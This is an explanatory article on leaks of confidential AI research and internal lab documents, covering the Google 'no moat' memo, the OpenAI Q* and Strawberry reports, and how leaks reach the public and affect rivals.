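# Leaks of private AI research and internal lab documents

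## What is a leak of private AI research?

A leak of private AI research happens when a source with legitimate access to an AI developer's confidential material passes it, deliberately or accidentally, to people who are not allowed to have it. The source does not have to be a person. The people with legitimate access to a secret form its circle, which can be three researchers or a company's entire staff and often includes outsiders such as reviewers, business partners and lawyers.

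AI developers used to publish more of their methods. Google researchers, for example, described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a public paper in 2017. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, attributes the decline in openness to commercial interests. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year ahead needs roughly a third of the computing power its rivals need for the same result.

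### What developers keep private

Training methods are the broadest kind of private material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights and include nearly anything that makes a model cheaper, faster or more capable: the architecture (the layout of the network), ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training run, and ways of running the finished model at lower cost. Some take a few sentences to explain, while others fill tens of thousands of lines of code. Their size is not a reliable guide to their value, which makes them harder to guard. For example, the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, is simple enough that it could leak through an overheard phone call.

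Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are stored in files that a developer can keep on a few secured servers. Anyone who obtains the files can run the model immediately. A method, by contrast, is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but it can then improve every later model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned it before publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

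Source code often contains methods in their most exact form. Developers also keep private their unannounced results, plans (such as release dates, budgets or a coming share sale) and safety assessments, which record how a model behaved in tests for behavior such as deception or helping with cyberattacks. Rival engineers can learn little from plans and assessments about how to build anything, but investors, regulators and reporters care about them a great deal.

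Only some of this material counts as a trade secret. Under the American legal test described in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the information must not be generally known, it must have economic value because it is not known, and its holder must take reasonable precautions to keep it secret. An embarrassing message between two executives could be confidential without having that kind of economic value, so a leak need not involve a trade secret. Because the test requires precautions, companies have a legal reason as well as a commercial one to control who sees their information.

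### How the material circulates

At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, much of that control happens in chat software. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there from May 2024 to June 2025, described the company in a blog post after leaving. OpenAI does not use email, according to Thubron, in *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*. Staff work in separate workspaces of the chat program Slack, with layers of permissions, and Gizmodo adds that engineers may not discuss their projects in detail outside the company. Willison (2025) notes from the same post that OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in little more than a year. A document open to all staff would therefore have had three times as many possible readers by the end of that period, even if nobody had decided to share it more widely. Mathematical models of leak rates start from the assumption that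 every reader is a possible source. These details come from one former employee and describe only OpenAI up to mid-2025.

For sensitive projects, OpenAI goes further and applies need-to-know access, which restricts a secret to the people in the company whose work requires it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI calls this "tenting" and used it for o1, its first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before answering).

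Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an invented company to show what a need-to-know rule changes. A researcher who chooses training data wants to know how a colleague's secret training recipe depends on that data. Without the rule, the colleague pastes the full recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher downloads it to a laptop. Nobody can say afterwards how many copies exist. With even an informal rule, the head of the recipe team sends only a summary of how the data affects the result, since the researcher doesn't need the recipe itself.

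Real organisations accumulate stray copies in any case. The same study lists local notebooks, email attachments, chat logs, abandoned code repositories, conference slides and drafts of papers, as well as people's memories, which no permission system can control. Former employees may not realise that something they know is a company secret.

Developers deliberately share some of this material with outsiders. Authors send drafts to reviewers, and companies grant early access, which lets chosen outsiders use a model or read a document before release. In 2026, for example, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had not released its Mythos model widely but was using it with partners to find and close security holes. What outsiders receive varies widely. In an October 2023 post quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said it shared the weights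 of its unreleased models with no outside company except Microsoft. Other outsiders reached its most capable models through an API, a connection that carries questions to the model and answers back. A tester with API access can report what a model does but will usually know little about how the company made it.

### What does not count as a leak

An outsider who breaks into a server and copies a model's weights has stolen them rather than leaked them, because the intruder never had them legitimately. Security specialists often group theft and leaks together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, list a hacker who takes material and an insider who passes it on as two of the 44 threats in a single catalogue. (An insider is a current or former employee or contractor of the organisation that holds the secret.) This grouping makes sense for a security team, since the loss is the same,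 but it makes less sense for someone asking how long a secret survives among the people who know it. A leak depends on those people, while a break-in depends mostly on the attacker and the organisation's defences.

Some cases sit awkwardly on the line, and the same catalogue has good examples of them:

- An intelligence officer at a conference steers a friendly conversation until a researcher gives something away. The researcher had the knowledge legitimately and passed it on, so this is a leak, even though a hostile outsider arranged it.
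- An engineer leaves a database open to the internet by mistake. This is a leak too, since readers have no protection to defeat.
- An AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase completes one engineer's line of code with another team's secret algorithm. The software had access and the engineer did not, which is why the source of a leak need not be a person.
- An employee uploads proprietary files and leaves to start a company, as US prosecutors alleged in an indictment in 2025. The prosecutors described a plan to steal. It is also a leak from the moment the files reach anyone outside the circle.

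Competitors can also learn a lab's private techniques without a leak. Researchers at different companies read the same papers and work on the same problems, and some advantages last only weeks before another group finds the same thing. Outsiders can also infer some of a model's design from its answers, speed and published test scores. Researchers have used ordinary API access to extract the embedding matrices of OpenAI models, which are the tables that turn pieces of text into numbers. A rival shipping a similar technique six months later is therefore weak evidence of a leak on its own.

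An authorised disclosure is not a leak, but the same document can be leaked and then officially published within a few months. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The announcement made the document's existence public but not its contents. On 29 September Deutscher (2026), in *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*, reported on what the leaked filing contained. On 26 October Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The cover names two outside law firms and a group of banks led by Goldman Sachs, which suggests how widely such a document can be shared outside the company.

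Courts can also force material into the open. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand documents from the other, a process known as discovery. The case had brought out thousands of pages of internal documents by the time a jury sat in April 2026, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk trial against Sam Altman to reveal OpenAI power struggle*. They included Brockman's private journal, in which he had written in 2017, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." Nobody knew of the journal until January 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. That month the judge quoted from it in the order that sent the case to trial, Fortune (2026) reported. Emails and text messages followed at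 the trial, and some were embarrassing enough to inspire parody songs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The effect on the public was much like that of a very large leak, but nobody had broken a confidence, because the law required the disclosure. Studies of how long companies keep secrets should count such documents separately, since their release date depends on a court's schedule and is weak evidence of how well the people who knew kept the secret.

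### Existence leaks and method leaks

Suppose a laboratory discovers that it can halve the cost of training a model by showing the model its data in a particular order. An employee tells a friend at another company, "We've halved our training costs." This is an existence leak, which reveals that a result exists but nothing about how it works. If the employee also sends the friend the internal page with the order, the settings and the code that sorts the data, that is a method leak, which gives others enough detail to reproduce the work.

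An existence leak helps a rival, who then knows that a search for the saving can succeed and can move people onto the problem. Many leaks could fall between revealing that the saving exists and giving the complete recipe. The employee might say, "It has to do with the order of the data." That rules out most of the places a rival would otherwise have to look, and a strong team might need nothing more. When the idea is very compact, naming it may come close to explaining it. A leak's usefulness also depends on who receives it. Someone without the computing power to follow a complete recipe can make little direct use of it, but could still sell it to a company that has the power.

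Press reports about OpenAI's Astra model in 2026 probably belong in this middle ground, if insiders were the source. Fortune (2026) described the alarm that followed reports that Astra used a new, more efficient architecture. Safety researchers worried that such designs would make a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, joined the public debate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied that other developers might take this approach further even if OpenAI did not. A general description of the design was enough for a serious argument about its dangers, but presumably not enough for an engineer to build it.

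Internal rules affect what kind of leak can happen. In the fictional company that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, the researcher who received only a summary could reveal that an efficient recipe existed, and perhaps what kind of data suited it, but not the recipe itself.

### How a leak reaches the public

Most public leaks go through four steps. In the first, a copy or an account leaves the circle. A copy is the document, file or code itself, while an account is what somebody says about it. The difference affects every later step, because a copy can be checked for forgery and may carry traces of whoever held it, whereas an account depends on the speaker's memory and honesty. A reporter can partly make up for that weakness by using many sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen.

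Next, someone passes the material on to an audience. This may be the insider who took it or a stranger who got it indirectly, like the anonymous user who posted an internal Google memo on a public chat server in 2023. The reasons range from carelessness to conscience, and the law protects some disclosures by whistleblowers, insiders who share information to expose wrongdoing or danger.

The third step is publication, by a newspaper, a newsletter or an anonymous social media account. Many leaks are presumably never published. If a departing researcher takes a training method to a competitor, neither has any reason to publicize it. The public record therefore probably undercounts method leaks in particular, and any estimate of how often AI secrets leak will be too low if it is based on published cases.

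Finally, someone confirms that the material is genuine. The company may admit it, a second news organisation may find its own sources, or an official version may appear, as it did for Anthropic's share-sale filing. Until then, readers have trouble telling a leak from a rumour or a forgery, and a company that declines to comment can leave the question unresolved for a long time. Companies sometimes confirm a leak unintentionally by demanding that a website take down a file because it contains their confidential code.

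## How did Google's "no moat" memo become public?

In April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, argued in an internal document that Google and OpenAI were both losing to free AI models that anyone could download and improve. The full text was on the internet by early May. The public knows where it surfaced but not who leaked it.

### From an internal post to a newsletter

Sernau posted the document on an internal Google system in early April, according to the Bloomberg report *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023). Colleagues shared it thousands of times over the next few weeks. That figure is the best evidence of how far the memo spread, but it comes from a single unnamed person who had no permission to discuss company matters.

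An anonymous person posted a copy of the memo on a public server on Discord, a chat service. The Next Platform reported that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm that publishes a newsletter on chips and AI, got it from there. SemiAnalysis published the text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). In a preface, Patel and Ahmad wrote that they had verified the document, but they did not explain how. They had changed the formatting and removed links to internal web pages. They added that the anonymous person had given permission to republish it, though the text presumably belonged to Google.

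The memo ends with a timeline of progress in open AI models, whose last entry is for 15 April. Either Sernau kept adding to the document after first posting it, or Bloomberg's date is slightly early. In both cases, the copy that reached Discord probably left Google no earlier than 15 April, at most 19 days before SemiAnalysis published it.

On the first day, readers were not given the author's name and had only SemiAnalysis's word that the memo was genuine. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called the description of the source vague but thought the text looked real, and found the analysis worth reading even if the memo was fake. That is a reasonable attitude to an argument built from public facts, but not to a leaked test result, which is only valuable if it is genuine.

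Bloomberg named Sernau the next day. He did not respond to its reporters, and a Google spokesperson did not comment on the memo's content. Fortune also got no reply from Sernau or Alphabet, Google's parent company (Daniel, 2023, *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*).

Two months later, on 10 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, came close to officially confirming the memo in a podcast interview, The Verge's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (2023). When the host asked whether it was real, Hassabis replied, "I think that memo was real," and added that Google engineers often write such documents and that some of them leak and go viral. He had not read this one in detail. The host's introduction to the episode presented his answer as a plain confirmation, which slightly overstated it. There is still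 little reason to doubt that the memo was real, since SemiAnalysis had checked the text, Bloomberg had found its author and Google had not disowned it.

Who took the memo out of Google, and why, remains unknown. The person who shared it on Discord may have been an employee or may have received the copy from one. An employee could have leaked it because they agreed with Sernau or because they wanted to embarrass Google.

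No one has published a count of the memo's readers. Thousands of shares could mean fewer readers than shares, if the same people kept passing the memo around, or many more, if some shares went to large groups. The number of people who could open the internal post is also unknown, but it could have been very large, since The Next Platform described Google as having thousands of researchers and tens of thousands of software engineers. Estimating a per-person leak rate from this case would require guessing how many people had access.

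### What Sernau argued

The investor Warren Buffett popularised the word "moat" for a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors, such as its size, patents or a famous brand. Sernau claimed that the big AI developers had no such advantage.

His argument began with LLaMA, a Meta language model whose weights had leaked in early March 2023. Outsiders improved it within days. On 12 March one developer had it running very slowly on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. The next day researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions, and another developer's software let people do similar training in hours on one consumer graphics card. By 18 March the model ran at a usable speed on a MacBook.

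Sernau gave much of the credit to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a Microsoft technique for adjusting a finished model cheaply. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. In ordinary fine-tuning, an engineer may change every number in a matrix W. With LoRA, the engineer leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, a full correction has 100 million numbers. If B has 4 columns and A has 4 rows, they have 80,000 numbers in total, 1,250 times fewer. Sernau wrote that LoRA could make updates up to several thousand times smaller and that a typical update cost about $100.

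Sernau thought the most important property of these updates was that people could stack them. One person could add instruction-following, and another could then add dialogue. Each update is simple, but many together can be as complex as a full retraining. A company that trains a new giant model from scratch throws away the improvements people made to the old one. He concluded that a crowd making quick changes to small models would overtake a company making slow changes to a large one, and that customers would then refuse to pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

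His evidence that this was already happening was weaker than his argument. He relied on a chart from the makers of Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that cost $300 to train. They had used GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to grade each model's answers. With ChatGPT's score set at 100%, LLaMA got 68%, Alpaca 76% and Vicuna 92%, one point below Google's chatbot, Bard. Sernau himself called the grading method suspect. He also cited a test in which human judges either preferred Koala, a Berkeley model, to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half of the time, though when they did have a preference, they chose ChatGPT slightly more often.

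Sernau advised Google to lead the open developers instead of competing with them. He suggested that it publish the weights of some small models and aim for the position it already had with Chrome and Android, where outsiders build on a platform that Google owns. He saw Meta as the one clear winner from the LLaMA leak, because outsiders were now improving its design for free.

He also wrote that Google researchers were regularly leaving for other companies, so Google could assume that its competitors knew everything it knew. He didn't say how many had left or give an example of a method that one of them had taken to another company, so this is an insider's impression, though he was well placed to form one.

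### One engineer's opinion

Many readers encountered the memo through headlines that made it sound like an official admission by Google. SemiAnalysis put "Google" before the quotation in its title, and Bloomberg wrote in its headline that a top engineer "admits" Google is falling behind. In their preface, however, Patel and Ahmad described the document as one employee's opinion and said that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it.

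There is no public evidence that Google's managers commissioned or approved the memo. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had recently told investors that a decade of work on AI had put the company in a good position. Hassabis told The Verge that such documents were "just opinions" and that he disagreed with this one's conclusions. The memo was not a research result either, since Sernau ran no experiment for it and his timeline lists only things that people outside Google had already done in public.

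Google later did part of what he recommended. The model database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists several of Google DeepMind's Gemma models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. These include Gemma 2 from 2024 and Gemma 4 from April 2026. But there is no sign that the memo caused this, and Google has kept its flagship Gemini models closed.

### The forecast in late 2026

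Sernau wrote that open alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI's models unless the company changed its stance. He used "open source" loosely. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires. His forecast should therefore be judged by how open-weight models have done.

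Three years after publishing the memo, SemiAnalysis checked how open models had compared with closed ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) scored old models on four tests from the period, with the era's best result on each test set to 100. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7. Llama 2, which Meta released a few months after Sernau wrote, averaged 39.9. No open model closed that gap until Llama 3.1 in July 2024, about fifteen months after Sernau had described the best open models as "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". The version that closed it had 405 billion parameters, whereas Sernau had wanted Google to pay more attention to models with fewer than 20 billion. The Vicuna chart probably misled him because a small model trained on ChatGPT's conversations picks up ChatGPT's style more easily than its knowledge.

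Since then, open models have stayed close behind closed ones without taking a lasting lead. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the best closed model was last not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six on a stricter test that required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the average at three months, so by this measure the gap has grown slightly.

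Cloutier and colleagues reached a more hopeful result, finding that the time open models need to catch up has roughly halved with each generation. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the study treats as the start of the era of AI agents, but six months to match its OpenAI rival, GPT-5.2. The two findings are compatible because Cloutier and colleagues measure the time until an open model passes the first closed model of a new kind, and by then the closed developers have usually released something better. Open developers can therefore match the first model of each kind sooner and still be just as far behind the current leader.

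The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. A closed model had first reached 337 about 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lags measured on the day of release show no steady trend. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo in late 2026.

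The gap is wider in some fields, such as computer security, where Barry measured it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All of these comparisons leave out models that closed developers have built but not released, and Epoch AI cautions that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. The true gap is probably larger than the published figures.

Some evidence supports Sernau. Cloutier and colleagues noted in August 2026 that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, although they still preferred Fable for daily work. Sernau was also right that capable models would run on ordinary machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier models of a year or less before. But the developers who now lead in open models are not the hobbyists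 with laptops he had in mind. Amazon's Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters.

His commercial forecast has been the least accurate. Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models closed, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Sernau's forecast applied only if the free models were comparable in quality, and many customers evidently think a lead of a few months is worth paying for. Many other customers use open models. Cloutier and colleagues reported that Fireworks, a company that runs these models for customers, was handling twice as much text per day as OpenAI's API had at the end of March.

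Sernau was half right about secrecy. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and the others work out how it was done, partly by training their own models on answers from the leader's models. "Nothing stays secret forever," they write. But the closed developers have kept making new discoveries, and a company can stay ahead even if it loses all its secrets within a year, as long as it makes discoveries faster than it loses them.

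### What a rival could learn from it

The memo gave competitors an insider's view of Google's weaknesses but no new technical methods, because LoRA and the models Sernau discussed were already public. Sernau wrote that Google was making too little use of LoRA, even though the technique affected some of its most ambitious projects. He added that two cheap ways of building training data, generating it with existing models and taking it from other projects, were not the main approaches at Google. He also wrote that senior researchers were leaving for OpenAI, which a rival's recruiters could act on immediately. Technical documents rarely contain this kind of information, since engineers have little reason to write down what their company is failing to do.

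Sernau also mentioned in passing something called "our own Cerebra", a family of models called ULM, and the title of what appears to be an internal paper on training data. The memo thus leaked the existence of all three, though this information was probably not valuable.

A rival could not tell from the text how many people at Google agreed with Sernau. An executive who took the memo for company policy would have wrongly expected Google to loosen its hold on its best models. A leaked training recipe is much less likely to mislead a rival in this way, because the rival's engineers can test it, whatever the author's managers think of it. But a recipe may reveal little about a company's doubts or plans. Sernau's memo also interested people who had no use for a recipe, such as investors, reporters and anyone deciding whether to take a job at Google.

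Documents like this one are also harder to protect. Sernau wrote the memo for colleagues to debate, and it spread inside Google because people found it interesting and could share it. A company loses fairly little by restricting a training recipe to the team that needs it, but restricting a strategy memo in the same way hides it from most of the people who might have objected to it.

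## What did the leaks about OpenAI's reasoning research reveal?

Insiders told reporters about OpenAI's research on reasoning almost ten months before the company released anything from it. The press first reported on the project in November 2023 under the name Q* (pronounced "Q star"), and again in July 2024 under the name Strawberry. OpenAI released the first o1 models that September. The leaks mostly revealed that the research existed and gave rivals very little they could copy. Rivals still caught up quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, along with its training method, in January 2025, so the case is a reasonable test of how much knowing that a result exists helps a competitor.

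### The Q* reports

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed four days later to take him back. The next day The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had made a breakthrough. According to Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project*, the site said that a new model called Q* could solve maths problems it had not seen before.

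Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed people who said that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The two sources didn't specify the dangers the letter described. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the staff who supposedly wrote it did not respond.

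Most of what Reuters printed about Q* itself seems to have come from one person. This person said the model could solve certain maths problems at the level of grade-school students when given a great deal of computing power, and that this had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters could not verify these claims, and it had no test scores or information about how OpenAI had trained the model.

Grade-school maths mattered because language models of the time often failed at problems with several steps. A model that could reliably solve new ones might also be able to follow other kinds of long argument.

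Reuters had better support for its report that OpenAI had an "AI scientist" team, which multiple sources confirmed, than for the talk of a threat to humanity. One person said the team combined two earlier groups, Code Gen and Math Gen, and was working on reasoning. A competitor could also learn more from these details, since they showed where OpenAI was putting its researchers.

Altman soon came close to confirming the project. BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?* reported that when The Verge asked him about Q\*, he declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak". He presumably would not have called a pure invention a leak, but he did not say which parts were true. Two people familiar with the project also told The Atlantic that OpenAI was working on the algorithm and had applied it to maths problems, though they doubted that it was a breakthrough worth fearing.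 Futurism's *Star F\*ckers* reported that Altman again refused to discuss Q\* in a later podcast interview, but admitted that his company leaked. A few weeks after the interview, the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers it accused of leaking.

### Did the board receive a letter?

Other reporters soon contradicted the story about the letter. A source told The Verge's Alex Heath that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* noted that Heath had one source and Reuters had two, and that either story could be true even if OpenAI had made no breakthrough. A week later, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), two people familiar with the board's thinking told the news site The Messenger that the board had received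 no letter and that it was not clear anyone had written one.

OpenAI's response did not settle the matter. One of Reuters' sources said that in a message to staff, the company had acknowledged both Q* and a letter. A spokesperson said that the message, from the executive Mira Murati, only warned staff about certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy. Both descriptions could fit the same message, since a warning about a story on the letter would have to mention the letter.

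Later evidence makes it unlikely that Q* caused the dismissal:

- In December 2023 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, told The Wall Street Journal that the decision was not about AI safety, Fortune (2023) reported.
- In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. They found that the decision came from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The summary mentions neither Q* nor a letter.
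- In video testimony at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Toner said that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

The review is the broadest of these sources, although OpenAI commissioned it and published only a summary. None of the sources proves that the letter never existed. Reuters' sources had called the letter one factor among a longer list of grievances, and researchers could have drafted a warning that never reached the directors or that the directors did not act on. But no copy is known to have become public by the time of the trial, about two and a half years after the first report, even though thousands of pages of internal documents had come out through the lawsuit.

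A different document did reach the directors. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, testified in a 2025 deposition that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He used a form of disappearing email because he worried that the memo would leak. Someone who heard second-hand that a leading scientist had sent the board a damning document could have mistaken it for a warning about a discovery. This is only a guess, but it would explain how Reuters' sources could have been sincere but wrong.

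### Strawberry and the five levels

Better evidence came in July 2024, when Reuters published *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’*. Its reporters had seen a copy of an internal OpenAI document in May, though they could not establish its exact date. They also had a source who could explain the document and described the plan as a work in progress. They reported that Strawberry was the new name for Q*.

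According to the document, OpenAI wanted the models to plan ahead, browse the web on their own and carry out what the company called "deep research". A "CUA", or computer-using agent, would take actions based on what the models found. OpenAI was training and testing the models on a "deep-research" dataset, and also planned to try them on the work of software and machine learning engineers. The document described what Strawberry was meant to enable, "but not how". Reuters could not find out what was in the dataset or how close the models were to release. Its source said that few people even inside OpenAI knew how Strawberry worked.

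The document was an accurate guide to OpenAI's product plans. In January 2025 the company released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser and runs on a model called Computer-Using Agent, and in February it released a research tool called Deep Research. A rival that took the Reuters story seriously would have had about half a year's notice of both.

Some of the other sources had only seen or heard presentations. Two people described demonstrations from earlier in the year of what OpenAI staff told them was Q*, which answered difficult science and maths questions that commercially available models could not. People who watch a demonstration can usually report what a system did, but not how often it fails or whether someone chose the questions to suit it. Four others had heard OpenAI privately tell developers and other outsiders that much better reasoning was close, so OpenAI was itself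 spreading the news that they passed on.

Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document that month that divided progress towards artificial general intelligence into five levels. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* listed them as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. At a company-wide meeting, leaders had told staff that OpenAI was at the first level but "on the cusp" of the second, human-level problem-solving. They had also shown a research project that they said had new, human-like reasoning skills. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the meeting but would not describe it, and Reuters could not determine whether the project was Strawberry.

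The news from that meeting reached Bloomberg within days, while the training method, which far fewer people knew, stayed out of the press.

Many readers were unimpressed. Siegler, in *'Strawberry' Fields of Research*, called the Reuters story vague and wondered why the agency had waited two months to publish it, though he supposed that reporters had spent the time looking for support. He also pointed out that Altman had already discussed agents publicly. Axios noted that eight months after the first rumours, OpenAI's latest product was GPT-4o, which combined text and images but did not reason like a person. OpenAI released the first o1 models about two months later, on 12 September. Noam Brown, one of the researchers who worked on them, announced them with a strawberry emoji.

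### How close the leaks came to the method

The most technical information came from a source who compared Strawberry to the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a method Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had published in 2022. A source, possibly the same person, said Strawberry included a special kind of post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a model after its main training run.

STaR trains a model on reasoning that the model wrote itself. Suppose researchers have 1,000 questions and the correct answers, but no worked solutions. They show the model a few examples of written reasoning and have it attempt every question. If it gets 300 right, they keep the reasoning it wrote for those 300. For the other 700, they give the model the correct answer as a hint and ask it to write reasoning that leads there. They keep the reasoning that reaches the correct answer, train the original model on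 everything they kept, and repeat the process with the improved model. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, trained directly on the answers, scored 73.0%.

Noah Goodman, one of STaR's creators, had no knowledge of Strawberry but told Reuters that STaR could in theory take language models beyond human-level intelligence. One weakness of STaR is that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning and then learn from that reasoning.

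OpenAI described o1's training in a September 2024 post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward, to improve the reasoning the model writes before answering, called its chain of thought. The model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed. Its results improved with more training and with more time to think about each question. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, while GPT-4o averaged 12%.

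The comparison with STaR was therefore a good hint. Both methods improve a model by training it on reasoning it wrote itself, and Zelikman and colleagues had noted that STaR approximates a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. But a team that ran STaR exactly as published would probably not have produced o1. OpenAI did not publish its reward rules, training data or algorithm, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Outsiders still can't say how similar the two methods are.

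Brown told Sequoia Capital after the release that even within OpenAI the path to o1 "was never clear" and that much of the earlier research had failed. A rival who learned only that OpenAI had succeeded would still have had to find out which approaches did not work.

### Did the leaks help rivals?

An existence leak can help a rival by making a risky project look worth starting. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI has found a way to train reasoning, and will start its own large project only if that chance rises above 50%. Because rumours of breakthroughs are common, it considers the November 2023 reports only twice as likely if the method exists as if it doesn't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, or 33%, so the company waits. The July reports rest partly on internal documents, so it considers them six times as likely if the method exists. The odds rise to 12:4, or 75%,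 and the company starts work.

These numbers are invented, but the dates limit how much such a company could have gained. The release of o1 would have convinced it anyway, so the July leaks could have saved it about two months. A bolder company that acted on the Q* reports could have saved almost ten months. A company already working on reasoning would have gained much less, perhaps only some confidence to spend more.

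Most of OpenAI's main competitors were in that last position. In October 2023, before the first reports on Q*, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind said in an interview that language models needed to search through many possible answers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to the Q* reports by saying that nearly every top laboratory was working on planning. He thought Q* was probably OpenAI's attempt at it and pointed out that the company had hired Brown, who had built AI systems for poker and Diplomacy. Brown had posted in June 2023 that he would try to generalize the methods behind those systems.

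Earlier papers had given rivals more than this. Understanding AI traced the public research within days of the leak:

- In 2021 OpenAI had a model write 100 solutions to each maths problem and used a second model, a verifier, to choose the best. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a single model 30 times larger.
- In January 2022 Google researchers showed that models solve more problems when they write out their reasoning.
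- In May 2023 OpenAI found that checking every step of a solution works better than checking only the whole. It had paid people to judge 800,000 steps.
- The same month, researchers from Princeton and Google DeepMind published Tree of Thoughts, which lets a model explore several lines of reasoning and abandon the bad ones.

Understanding AI guessed from these papers, the name Q* and Brown's background that OpenAI was combining a language model with the kind of search used by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and ideally training the combination with reinforcement learning. Q is standard notation in reinforcement learning for the value of an action, so the name itself was a small clue. OpenAI later confirmed the reinforcement learning, but its account of o1 does not mention a tree search, so a rival that followed the whole guess could have wasted months on search.

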